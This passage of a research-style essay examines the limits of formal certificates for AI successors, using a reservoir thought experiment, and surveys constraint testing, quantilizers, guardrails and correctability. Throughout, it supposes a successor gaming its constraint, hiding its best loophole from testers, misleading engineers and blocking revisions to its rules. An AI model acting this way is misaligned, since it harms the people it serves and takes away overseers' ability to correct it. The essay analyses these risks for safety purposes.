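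If the company would never have switched the successor on without a certificate, *E*₀ is zero, so no reduction in the chance of a violation can offset the new exposure, and every dry day results from approving the successor. The company might still be right to go ahead, because running the successor also has benefits, and the table counts harm to the town but not the value of the electricity.

Failures may also happen at the same time. Kershaw observed that most systems with backups are designed as if their parts fail independently, and that a common design fault can make them all fail at once. If fifty dams use successors certified against the same φ, one loophole could leave fifty towns without water in the same week, unable to supply each other.

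Finally, nobody knows *p*₁. The company can count how often successors break φ, but the remaining 2% are violations it hasn't thought of. If blocked successors move to the weir instead, *p*₁ stays at 10%, the break-even ratio falls from 5 to 1, and any relaxation leaves the town worse off. *p*₁ is also likely to be higher if the company gives the successor new powers because of the certificate, since the successor couldn't have built a weir without permission to order construction.

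A certificate is therefore likely to help where φ is close to the intent and the certified system isn't searching for ways around it, as with a compiler. People do overrate proofs when they see only a summary, and they do choose φ partly for convenience, but the proof still prevents many errors and doesn't make the remaining ones more common. There is much less evidence that people relax their other safeguards enough to cancel this gain. With a successor that maximises revenue, a certificate can do more harm than good even if people keep those safeguards, because φ may lead the successor to replace violations that the gauge would have revealed with ones that it can't. The company should then not reduce inspections because of the certificate until it has a way, independent of φ, to check that the town has water.

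## Writing and testing a better constraint

The closer φ comes to the intent, the less a successor can gain by exploiting the difference. Verification tools are little help in judging how close φ is, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out. But the engineers can look for loopholes in φ before the successor does, have someone else rewrite it from scratch, or replace it with a different kind of rule.

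### Testing the statement before trusting it

The simplest way to test φ is to prove that it gives the right result in cases where everyone already knows the answer. The engineers could prove that φ accepts an ordinary summer release and rejects a day with the gates shut. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* do this for mathematical definitions. The collection contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about new definitions. Together these make up more than a third of the collection, and about 98% of them have proofs. Some unfaithful statements still got through. People write such tests only for cases they have thought of, and the original φ would pass both of the engineers' tests because neither involves a weir.

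Some checks need less imagination. Suppose a rule says that whenever the town's intake valve is open, at least 50 litres a second flow in. A successor that keeps the valve shut satisfies this rule trivially. To detect this, a checker can replace the second half of the rule with a false statement, such as "1 equals 2". If the rule still holds, the valve never opens. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes an early report on such checks from IBM's hardware engineers, who typically found 20% of formulas trivially valid in their first verification runs, with each case pointing to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But φ would pass this check, because the successor actively keeps the level up.

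Another method is to plant faults in the program. If a faulty version still verifies, either the fault is harmless or the specification is too weak to rule it out. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, automated this with 40 kinds of fault and tried it on 794 real Dafny programs. They examined some of the undetected faults by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. However, the planted faults are small edits, which could not turn a gate schedule into a plan to build a weir.

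An automated search can find loopholes in a specification that ordinary tests miss. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications for programming tasks, then had GPT-5.3-Codex attack them by writing programs that gave wrong answers but still satisfied the specification. They kept the wrong answers as tests, which raised the average number per task from about 13 to 1,114, and added many more valid and invalid inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 68.78% of tasks on the original tests, but for only 44.44% on the enlarged ones. So for about a quarter of the tasks, the specification had passed only because the original tests were too weak. The language-model fees for building the new tests were only $58.89.

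The power company could do the same by running the successor's own search in simulation. It would use a planner to find the ten most profitable plans that satisfy φ, then show them to an engineer. This doesn't require a formal definition of harm, because anyone who reads "build a wall across the river below the gauge" will ask what happens to the town. But the planner can find only plans that the simulation can represent, so it will miss the wall if the engineers modelled gates and pumps but not contractors.

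### A tester weaker than the successor

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their wrong answers depends on the ability of the model that produces them. They had an advantage because older models wrote most of the specifications they attacked. A parent is in the opposite position, because the successor it would approve is more capable than anything it can use as a tester.

Suppose, in the earlier probability model, that one plan in ten million is a profitable loophole. A tester that considers a million plans has about a 10% chance of finding one, so it will probably report that φ is sound. A successor that considers 100 million plans has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one.

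Testers have some advantages. The company can run several of them, each searching in a different way, for months before it hands over the dam. It can also fix φ after each discovery, while the successor has only the loopholes that remain. But extra time makes up for a slow search better than for a lack of understanding. A tester that doesn't understand how rivers move sediment won't find a plan that depends on it, however long it runs.

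The candidate successor would be a strong enough tester, but if it expects to run the dam afterwards and cares only about revenue, it does better by reporting the minor loopholes and withholding the most profitable one. The loopholes it reports are still useful because the engineers can check them, but a lack of further reports doesn't show that no loopholes remain.

### Formalizing the intent twice

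The engineers can compare φ with a second formalization written independently. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) tried this in *SpecGuard* on programming tasks that come with a written description and a set of tests. If the two conflict, an AI agent can pass the tests only by ignoring what the user asked for.

SpecGuard uses three agents. One reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean. The third writes a connector, which matches each test to the part of the specification it concerns. Lean then checks a proof that no program *f* can satisfy both:

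¬∃*f* (Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)).

In one task, the description requires four-digit years, so year 1 becomes 0001. The researchers had corrupted the test to require 001. Lean only has to run the specification on year 1 and compare the results.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software issues. SpecGuard detected the most conflicts with Claude Fable 5 (72.8%) and proved the most with GPT-5.6 Sol (51.1%). A plain AI judge, which read the task and gave an opinion, detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard when both used GPT-5.6 Sol (60.2% against 57.0%), but it declared the other 39.8% of the broken tasks sound. Apart from the proofs, SpecGuard's main advantage was that it declared only 8.1% sound and returned "inconclusive" for most of the rest. On 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public software projects, SpecGuard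 detected nine, proved eight of those and was inconclusive on twelve.

The proof guarantees only that the formal versions of the description and the tests conflict. Lean can't check whether the translations are faithful, so the originals may not conflict. A manual audit of 60 certificates rated 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one certificate, the connector reported a mismatch whatever the test demanded, so Lean had checked a theorem unrelated to the test, although the verdict happened to be correct. Of the 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers audited, 69% also came from the connector.

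The same method needs a different theorem at the reservoir. Suppose a second team, which knows only that the town should have water, writes a statement ψ (psi) that at least 50 litres a second must reach the town's intake. There is no conflict between φ and ψ, because honest release satisfies both, so a check like SpecGuard's would find nothing wrong. The engineers should ask instead whether φ guarantees ψ:

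for every action *a* in *A*(π), φ(*a*) → ψ(*a*).

The weir is a counterexample because it satisfies φ but violates ψ. Once a search finds it, the company can demand a certificate for both φ and ψ.

The second team shouldn't see φ or the successor's plans, because it might copy their mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this danger in language models. The study gave three models a written requirement together with a C program that might or might not meet it, and asked for a specification. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs received such a specification. Of the specifications that wrongly passed, Wang and colleagues classified 111 as misled by the faulty code and 74 as too weak. The models ran with extended reasoning switched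 off and might do better with it on.

Keeping the teams apart doesn't help if they make the same assumption. In SpecGuard, one model plays all three agents within a run, so it may misread an ambiguous phrase the same way twice. People share assumptions too. Both φ and ψ are about the quantity of water, but neither requires it to be clean. The successor could satisfy both by keeping a pool at the gauge and pumping the outflow from the town's drains back up to its intake.

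### Whether AI can write faithful statements

A company that needs several versions of φ will probably ask AI to write them. *Verus-SpecGym* tested six models in May 2026 on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Contestants try to break one another's solutions with awkward inputs, which are also good tests of a specification. For example, a problem might ask for the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs looks reasonable, but it accepts wrong answers when the list contains the number more than once.

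| Model | Specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

Many of the faulty specifications accepted something they should have rejected, which is the kind of failure that should worry a parent most. GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 76.6% of problems when the tests checked only that a specification accepted what it should, but on 57.8% when they also included cases it should reject. The model often understood the problems well enough to solve them, writing correct Python programs for 153 of 187 tasks where its specification was wrong. It was less reliable as a reviewer, approving 49 of 191 of its own faulty specifications.

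Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher. SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones on 180 of 187 small programming tasks. But contest problems come with exact descriptions of what counts as a correct answer, whereas the engineers start with the phrase "water to use". Even with an exact description, a finite set of tests can miss an error.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the person who wants the program has the authority to say whether a specification is correct. Experts can't reliably take that person's place. In one case, reviewers had labelled a specification for finding the elements common to two lists as "strong". It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, but not every shared item to appear in the result, so an empty list satisfied it. An automated check exposed the error by altering correct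 outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them. AI-written conditions can also catch real mistakes, and they caught one in eight bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

Because the user's time is limited, Lahiri recommends asking about the cases where a misunderstanding is most likely. A system called TiCoder writes several programs for the same request, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. For example, if someone wants the elements shared by two lists that each contain 2 twice, they might have to choose whether the result should contain 2 once or twice. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

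The technique suits the reservoir case because residents don't need to read logic. A program could compare φ with ψ, find a situation that only one of them allows, and present it to a resident: "The gauge shows 2 metres and the riverbed below it is almost dry. Is that all right?" The resident would say no at once. However, the questions cover only differences between the statements the program has, so if none of them mentions clean water, nobody will be asked about the drains.

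### Listing what the successor may do

Each of these methods improves φ but still permits everything φ doesn't forbid. Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy depends on that default, because a search can always move to a plan that the ban overlooks. The engineers could reverse the default by listing what the successor may do and forbidding everything else. The list would allow it to set each gate within a certain range, start and stop the pumps and turbines, and sell electricity.

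This is much easier to prove than a claim about the river. The engineers only have to show that the program never issues a command outside the list, which is a property of the program itself. No command on the list orders building work, so the successor can't build the weir.

The list isn't enough alone, since it permits the successor to shut the gates and let the river run dry. It works best together with the original φ. A successor that can only operate gates and pumps leaves the riverbed mostly unchanged, so the old rule connecting level and flow is far more likely to stay true.

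This constraint makes the successor less useful. It could not fit a turbine to the river outlet, although that would make honest release more profitable and benefit everyone. It also could not hire someone to mend a cracked gate at night. The company will be tempted to add broader permissions, but a permission to pay maintenance invoices would bring the contractor back.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains why such a permission is hard to word. A poisonous burrito can look identical to a safe one in a picture, so a system should draw the boundary of "safe burrito" around actual burritos rather than pictures of them. Similarly, an invoice for a weir can look exactly like one for riverbank repairs. The permission therefore has to cover the work done on the river rather than the paperwork, and any proof of that again requires a model of the river.

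Even the short list leaves a loophole. Reservoirs collect silt, and operators sometimes open the lower gates to flush it out. A successor could time these flushes so that the silt settles just below the gauge and gradually forms a bar across the river. The bar would have part of the weir's effect, and every command used to form it would be on the list.

Some researchers have proposed listing permitted effects instead of commands, an approach called whitelisting. That would rule out the silt bar, provided nobody had listed a change in the riverbed as acceptable. But a proof would have to account for everything an action might change, which is far harder than checking a list of commands. A system that counts every unlisted change against itself also has a reason to stop others from changing things, such as a town mending its bridge. Counting only the changes the system causes brings back the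 problem of defining "cause". In a comment quoted in *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, the proposal's author expected it to help in the short to medium term but doubted it would hold up in much more capable systems.

### Forbidding by purpose

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey the wording of a rule and defeat its aim. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory, an American taxpayer, wanted to sell shares held by a company she owned. If the company had handed them over to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, which received the shares, passed them to her and dissolved within days. Formally, this was a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose.

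Many countries have since put this idea into a general anti-avoidance rule, which applies across the tax code without listing particular schemes. The British version, from 2013, covers an arrangement if a tax advantage was one of its main purposes and no one could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. The factors to consider include whether the arrangement fits the policy behind the law, whether it involves contrived steps, and whether it aims to exploit a shortcoming in the rules.

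The weir would fail such a test because its only function is to keep the gauge at 2 metres without supplying the town. But the test is hard to write in logic. One attempt would be to forbid any plan that the successor would not have chosen if φ didn't exist. Without φ, the successor would hold the water back and earn 100, so it builds the weir only because of φ, and the rule forbids it. But the successor would not choose honest release without φ either, so the rule also forbids honest compliance.

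Tax law has the same problem. Someone who pays into a pension to get tax relief is acting for a tax advantage, and the government wants people to do that. This is why the British rule also refers to the policy behind the law. At the reservoir, the corresponding test is whether a plan serves the town's need for water, but if the engineers could state that formally, they would already have put it in φ.

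A purpose rule therefore needs a judge. The company could appoint a panel to review building work and require a proof that the successor never orders such work without the panel's signed approval. This is about as easy to prove as compliance with the permitted list, because both proofs concern the program's commands. The approval rule also allows useful projects. The table compares three arrangements, all keeping the original condition on the level at the gauge.

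| Plan | Level condition only | With a permitted list | With a panel for building work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water back | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Build the weir | permitted | forbidden | forbidden, if the panel understands it |
| Build a weir that creates a boating lake | permitted | forbidden | depends on the panel |
| Fit a turbine to the river outlet | permitted | forbidden | permitted after review |
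| Flush silt until it forms a bar | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The panel adds delay and weakens the guarantee. The certificate proves that the panel approved the work, but not that it was right to. A boating lake has a real commercial purpose, as many tax schemes do after an adviser has revised them, and a more capable successor will be better at finding respectable reasons for what it plans to build. The panel also has to understand each plan before work starts, because a town's month without water can't be undone, whereas a tax authority can challenge a scheme afterwards and recover the money with interest. The panel never reviews the silt bar, because flushing silt isn't building work and so doesn't need its approval.

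## Limiting the search and keeping the constraint correctable

None of these arrangements stops the silt bar, and a more capable successor would probably find other plans like it. Some researchers accept that φ will have loopholes and instead try to design a successor that is unlikely to choose one, or that at least leaves people able to repair φ when it does.

### Picking a good plan at random

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a design that picks a good plan at random instead of looking for the best one. It starts from a distribution γ (gamma) of actions that people trust. At the dam, this could be the plans that human operators would draw up, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected revenue, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random in proportion to its weight. If *q* is 1, it imitates the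 operators. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among the plans an operator might have made.

This puts a limit on harm. The quantilizer discards all but a share *q* of the probability and scales up the rest, so the probability *Q*(*a*) that it chooses action *a* is at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that *a* does, which is zero or more. Then

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

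The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the trusted distribution. Suppose a dry town counts as a harm of 1, and one in a thousand of the operators' plans includes the weir that would cause it, so the plans have an expected harm of 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which means the successor builds the weir with a probability of at most 10%. A maximiser choosing among the same plans would certainly build the weir if doing so earned the most.

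The earlier search model gives almost the same figure. If one plan in a thousand is a profitable loophole, a successor that considers 100 random plans has a 9.5% chance of finding one. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 searches about as hard as that successor, however capable it becomes. With *q* = 0.001, the bound rises to 1, so it no longer limits the probability of choosing a loophole.

The engineers don't have to define *c*, because the quantilizer doesn't use it. The bound holds for dry towns, dead fish and harms nobody has thought of, as long as the operators' own plans rarely cause them. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apple.

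The scheme is also suitable for certification, because the limit on *Q*(*a*), like the permitted list, concerns only the successor's program, though the engineers would still have to trust γ.

### Where the bound gives out

The bound covers only a single choice. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the silt bar example, suppose the operators flush silt once a day, in the morning or the evening with equal probability, and a bar forms only if twenty flushes in a row follow one particular pattern. The operators would produce that pattern by chance less than once in a million attempts. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses the time instead, and the time that fits the pattern always earns slightly more, it will pick that time every day and the bar will certainly form. The quantilizer makes each day's choice at most twice as likely as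 the operators would, but over twenty days these factors multiply to 2^20, or about a million.

The company could instead have the quantilizer choose one plan for all twenty days, which would at most double the chance of a bar. But the company would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans, and a successor's plan may have to cover decades of running the dam.

The bound is also useless if γ already contains disasters. If the operators' plans leave the town dry one time in fifty, then with *q* = 0.01 the bound allows an expected harm of 2, which is twice the harm of leaving the town dry for certain.

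A subtler problem arises when the unrecorded harms of some plans are offset by the unrecorded benefits of others. Suppose half of the operators' plans do unrecorded good worth 10 and the other half do unrecorded harm worth 10, so the effects average to zero. If the harmful half earns more recorded reward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from that half. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proved that when the unstated effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, quantilizers lose their guarantee and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

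Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. One was a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and only at *q* = 0.01. In pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

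It is also unclear where a company would get γ. The obvious source is a model trained to imitate the operators, but such models have a weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a situation with no precedent, a careful imitator must leave some probability on actions the operators would never take, because its training data don't show what they do there. It should leave more probability on simple behaviour. An agent that seeks reward can then exploit that probability. Cohen and colleagues proved this for agents with a limit on their KL divergence from the imitator, a measure of how far their choices depart from the imitator's. More training data hardly helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring.

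In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The model learned to send empty messages, and the student then sent empty replies, which scored a safe 0.5 out of 1. The tighter of two limits allowed a divergence of 10, which a quantilizer with *q* = 1/22,000 would also satisfy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the imitator probably assigned silence a far higher probability than it has among real teachers. A quantilizer built on such an imitator would have the same problem, because its bound is relative to the imitator, not to the people it imitates.

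Quantilizers do have one advantage over a KL limit, in that they cap the increase in each action's probability separately. KL divergence is an average, so an agent can make one very rare action vastly more likely and still stay within the limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not protect against occasional enormous errors in the reward.

The remaining objection is that limiting the amount of optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that the limit will not be worthwhile for this reason. The power company wants a more capable successor partly for plans that its operators would never think of, and γ gives those plans little or no weight.

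### Refusing what any plausible reading counts as harm

A quantilizer takes no account of what φ was for. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that does. It checks each proposed action and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail uses many theories about how the world works and what counts as harm, reweighted as data come in, instead of a safety constraint written by the developers.

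They illustrate the idea with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote can go against that member. Deferring to whichever member predicts the most harm avoids this, but a large committee may contain someone who objects to everything. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough. It ranks theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It refuses an action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold.

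Suppose the true theory starts with weight *p*. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α < δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. Data generated by the true theory rarely lower its weight by much, and the chance that its weight ever falls below δ*p* is at most δ. As long as its weight is at least δ*p*, it exceeds α, and because the combined weight of all theories can't exceed 1, the true theory passes the test. The highest estimate of harm among the theories kept is then at least the true probability of harm.

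Suppose the guardrail at the dam has three readings of what would harm the town:

| Reading of harm | Weight | Weir | Pumping drain water back to the intake | Honest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level at G falls below 2 metres | 0.90 | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Too little water reaches the town | 0.08 | harm | no harm | no harm |
| The town's water is dirty | 0.02 | no harm | harm | no harm |

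With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the second reading, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, so it blocks the weir. A guardrail that averaged the readings would put the chance of harm at 8%, and would allow the weir if its threshold were 10%. The cautious guardrail drops the third reading, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, so it permits the drain-water scheme. Lowering α to 0.01 would restore the third reading and block that scheme too.

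If the second reading is removed from the table, both remaining readings count the weir as harmless, so the guardrail permits it whatever the value of α. Evidence can't restore the missing reading, because its weight is zero and updating only multiplies that weight by some factor. The proof therefore requires the true theory to have some weight from the start. This is a weaker requirement than writing φ correctly, because the engineers only have to include the right reading among the candidates. But if nobody realized that the town's water was the point, the guardrail won't block the weir.

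Caution also limits what an agent can achieve. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a very small α, the agent rarely died but earned little reward, because the guardrail refused almost everything. With α near 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

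The gauge raises another problem. Suppose one theory defines harm as a dry town and another as a *record* of a dry town. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, but if the successor corrupts the records, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest a solution that works if the true theory includes tampering itself as harm. With a small enough α, that theory is probably still among those the guardrail uses when the successor first tries to tamper, so the guardrail can block the attempt.

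They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which would be specification hacking with the guardrail in place of φ. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a related danger, that the estimator itself might develop goals and understate harm to further them. They would train it only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what its predictions bring about. To cause a serious disaster, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in the training favours them. They proved that the chance of training one is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share.

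This is a serious answer to the worry about a treacherous guardrail, if both numbers are as small as they argue. It doesn't cover an honest guardrail that doesn't have the right interpretation of the constraint. Whether the estimator has enough data to recognise the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". The guarantee also excludes adversarial queries, which a revenue-maximising successor would produce if it kept trying plans until one got through.

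### Reading a stated goal as evidence

The engineers wrote φ for a river without a weir. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should take such facts into account by treating its stated goal as evidence of what the designer wanted and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests it. A literal robot that later meets lava may drive straight through. The robot they propose reasons that Alice would have written the same goal whether or not she minded lava, since it made no difference in her tests. In symbols,

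P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β*V*).

Here *V* is how well the robot would do by the true goal if it pursued the stated goal in the test setting, and β reflects the designer's competence. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over true goals. It then chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the goals it considers likely.

In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava much less often than a literal one. That remained true when it had only raw sensor data and no way to label lava. It had more trouble when its goal depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, which could mistake lava for a target.

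This reasoning applies to the successor at the dam. In an open river, a rule about the level at G and a rule about the town's supply lead to the same releases, so φ is equally good evidence for both. The weir is the first plan for which the two rules differ, so a cautious successor would avoid it even though nobody had mentioned weirs. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's initial range of goals includes something close to the true one, so the town's supply must again be among the candidate goals.

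The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Alice's robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and the successor might refuse to fit the turbine that makes honest release more profitable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that asks the designer to compare possible goals and picks the comparisons that should be most informative. It substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

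### Asking before a novel plan

A successor could also ask for help whenever it can't tell what its operators would do. Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator from Cohen's earlier work that keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that an operator will open a gate with probability 0.7 and leave it shut with probability 0.3, while another gives each action a probability of 0.5. The imitator opens the gate with probability 0.5, leaves it shut with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

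If the operators would never build a weir and the true model of them is among those the imitator keeps, it assigns building one a probability of exactly zero. A successor that must stay within a finite KL divergence of this imitator then can't build one. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As the imitator learns, its probability of asking eventually falls towards zero.

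This would fix the weakness they found in ordinary imitation, but they couldn't test it because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. They also expect it to limit how far a system can surpass the people it imitates. Asking doesn't help with a plan made up entirely of familiar steps. The operators flush silt in the morning about half the time, so every plausible model allows each of the twenty flushes that build the bar.

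Asking is useful only if the successor also accepts the answer, including a change to φ. A revenue maximiser has a reason to avoid changes that cost money. If the successor instead treats φ as evidence of what the engineers want, it has a reason to welcome corrections, because each one gives it more evidence. It loses that reason if it becomes certain of the wrong reading, for example that only the level at G matters. It will then treat a new rule about the town's water as a mistake by the engineers.

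### Whether correctability can be certified

The company could make these properties part of the certificate. It would require a proof that the successor loads any new version of φ that the engineers sign, stops when they order it to, asks before carrying out any novel plan, and approves only successors that do the same.

A pessimist can reply that this only moves the specification gap, because "novel" and "asks" also need formal definitions. The successor can assemble a new plan from familiar steps, or put the weir on page 140 of a maintenance plan and obtain a genuine signature. It can load every revision faithfully and still make revisions unlikely, for example by sending reports that are accurate about G but omit the town, or by hiring away the engineer who inspects the river. Each of these tactics follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, which was to let people repair this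 kind of failure. The successor also has a motive to prevent revisions, because one that forced it to release water honestly would cut its revenue from 98 to 70. A loophole here is worse than one in φ because it can take away the means of closing both.

The mathematical guarantees support the pessimist because the guardrail, the imitator and inverse reward design all need the truth, or something close to it, among their candidates, and none provides a way to check that it is there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also proposes an AI guardrail, suggests using another instance of the same system to guard the first when the stakes are high. That helps if the two make different mistakes, but a second copy trained on the same data will probably be missing the same interpretation.

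An optimist can answer that much of correctability concerns the program and not the world. Engineers can state exactly that when a message with a valid signature arrives, the program loads it before issuing another command, and they can prove this without a model of the river. The same statement would apply at every dam, bank and laboratory, so many more people would look for faults in it than will ever study one town's φ. It is also a more modest requirement, because a stop order only has to work once somebody has noticed a problem, while φ has to classify correctly every plan the successor might consider. With weekly inspections, a weir causes at most seven dry days if the engineers can then stop the successor and open the river, but the town may stay dry indefinitely if they can't.

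The optimist's best argument is that some protections don't require a definition of interference. Let *c* now be the harm done by misleading the engineers or preventing a revision. The quantilizer's bound applies to this *c* as to any other, even though nobody has defined it. If human operators would mislead their engineers in one plan in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so with probability at most 1%. The regress then ends in a claim about how operators behave, which the company can investigate, rather than in another formal statement. But here too, the bound weakens when the quantilizer is used repeatedly.

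The optimist seems right that a company can prove a successor will accept a revision, but the pessimist seems right that it has no comparable way to prove the engineers will find out they need one. If the weir is in place and nobody looks at the river below it, the engineers have no reason to send a correction, so even a successor that would obey one at once will go on holding the level at 2 metres.
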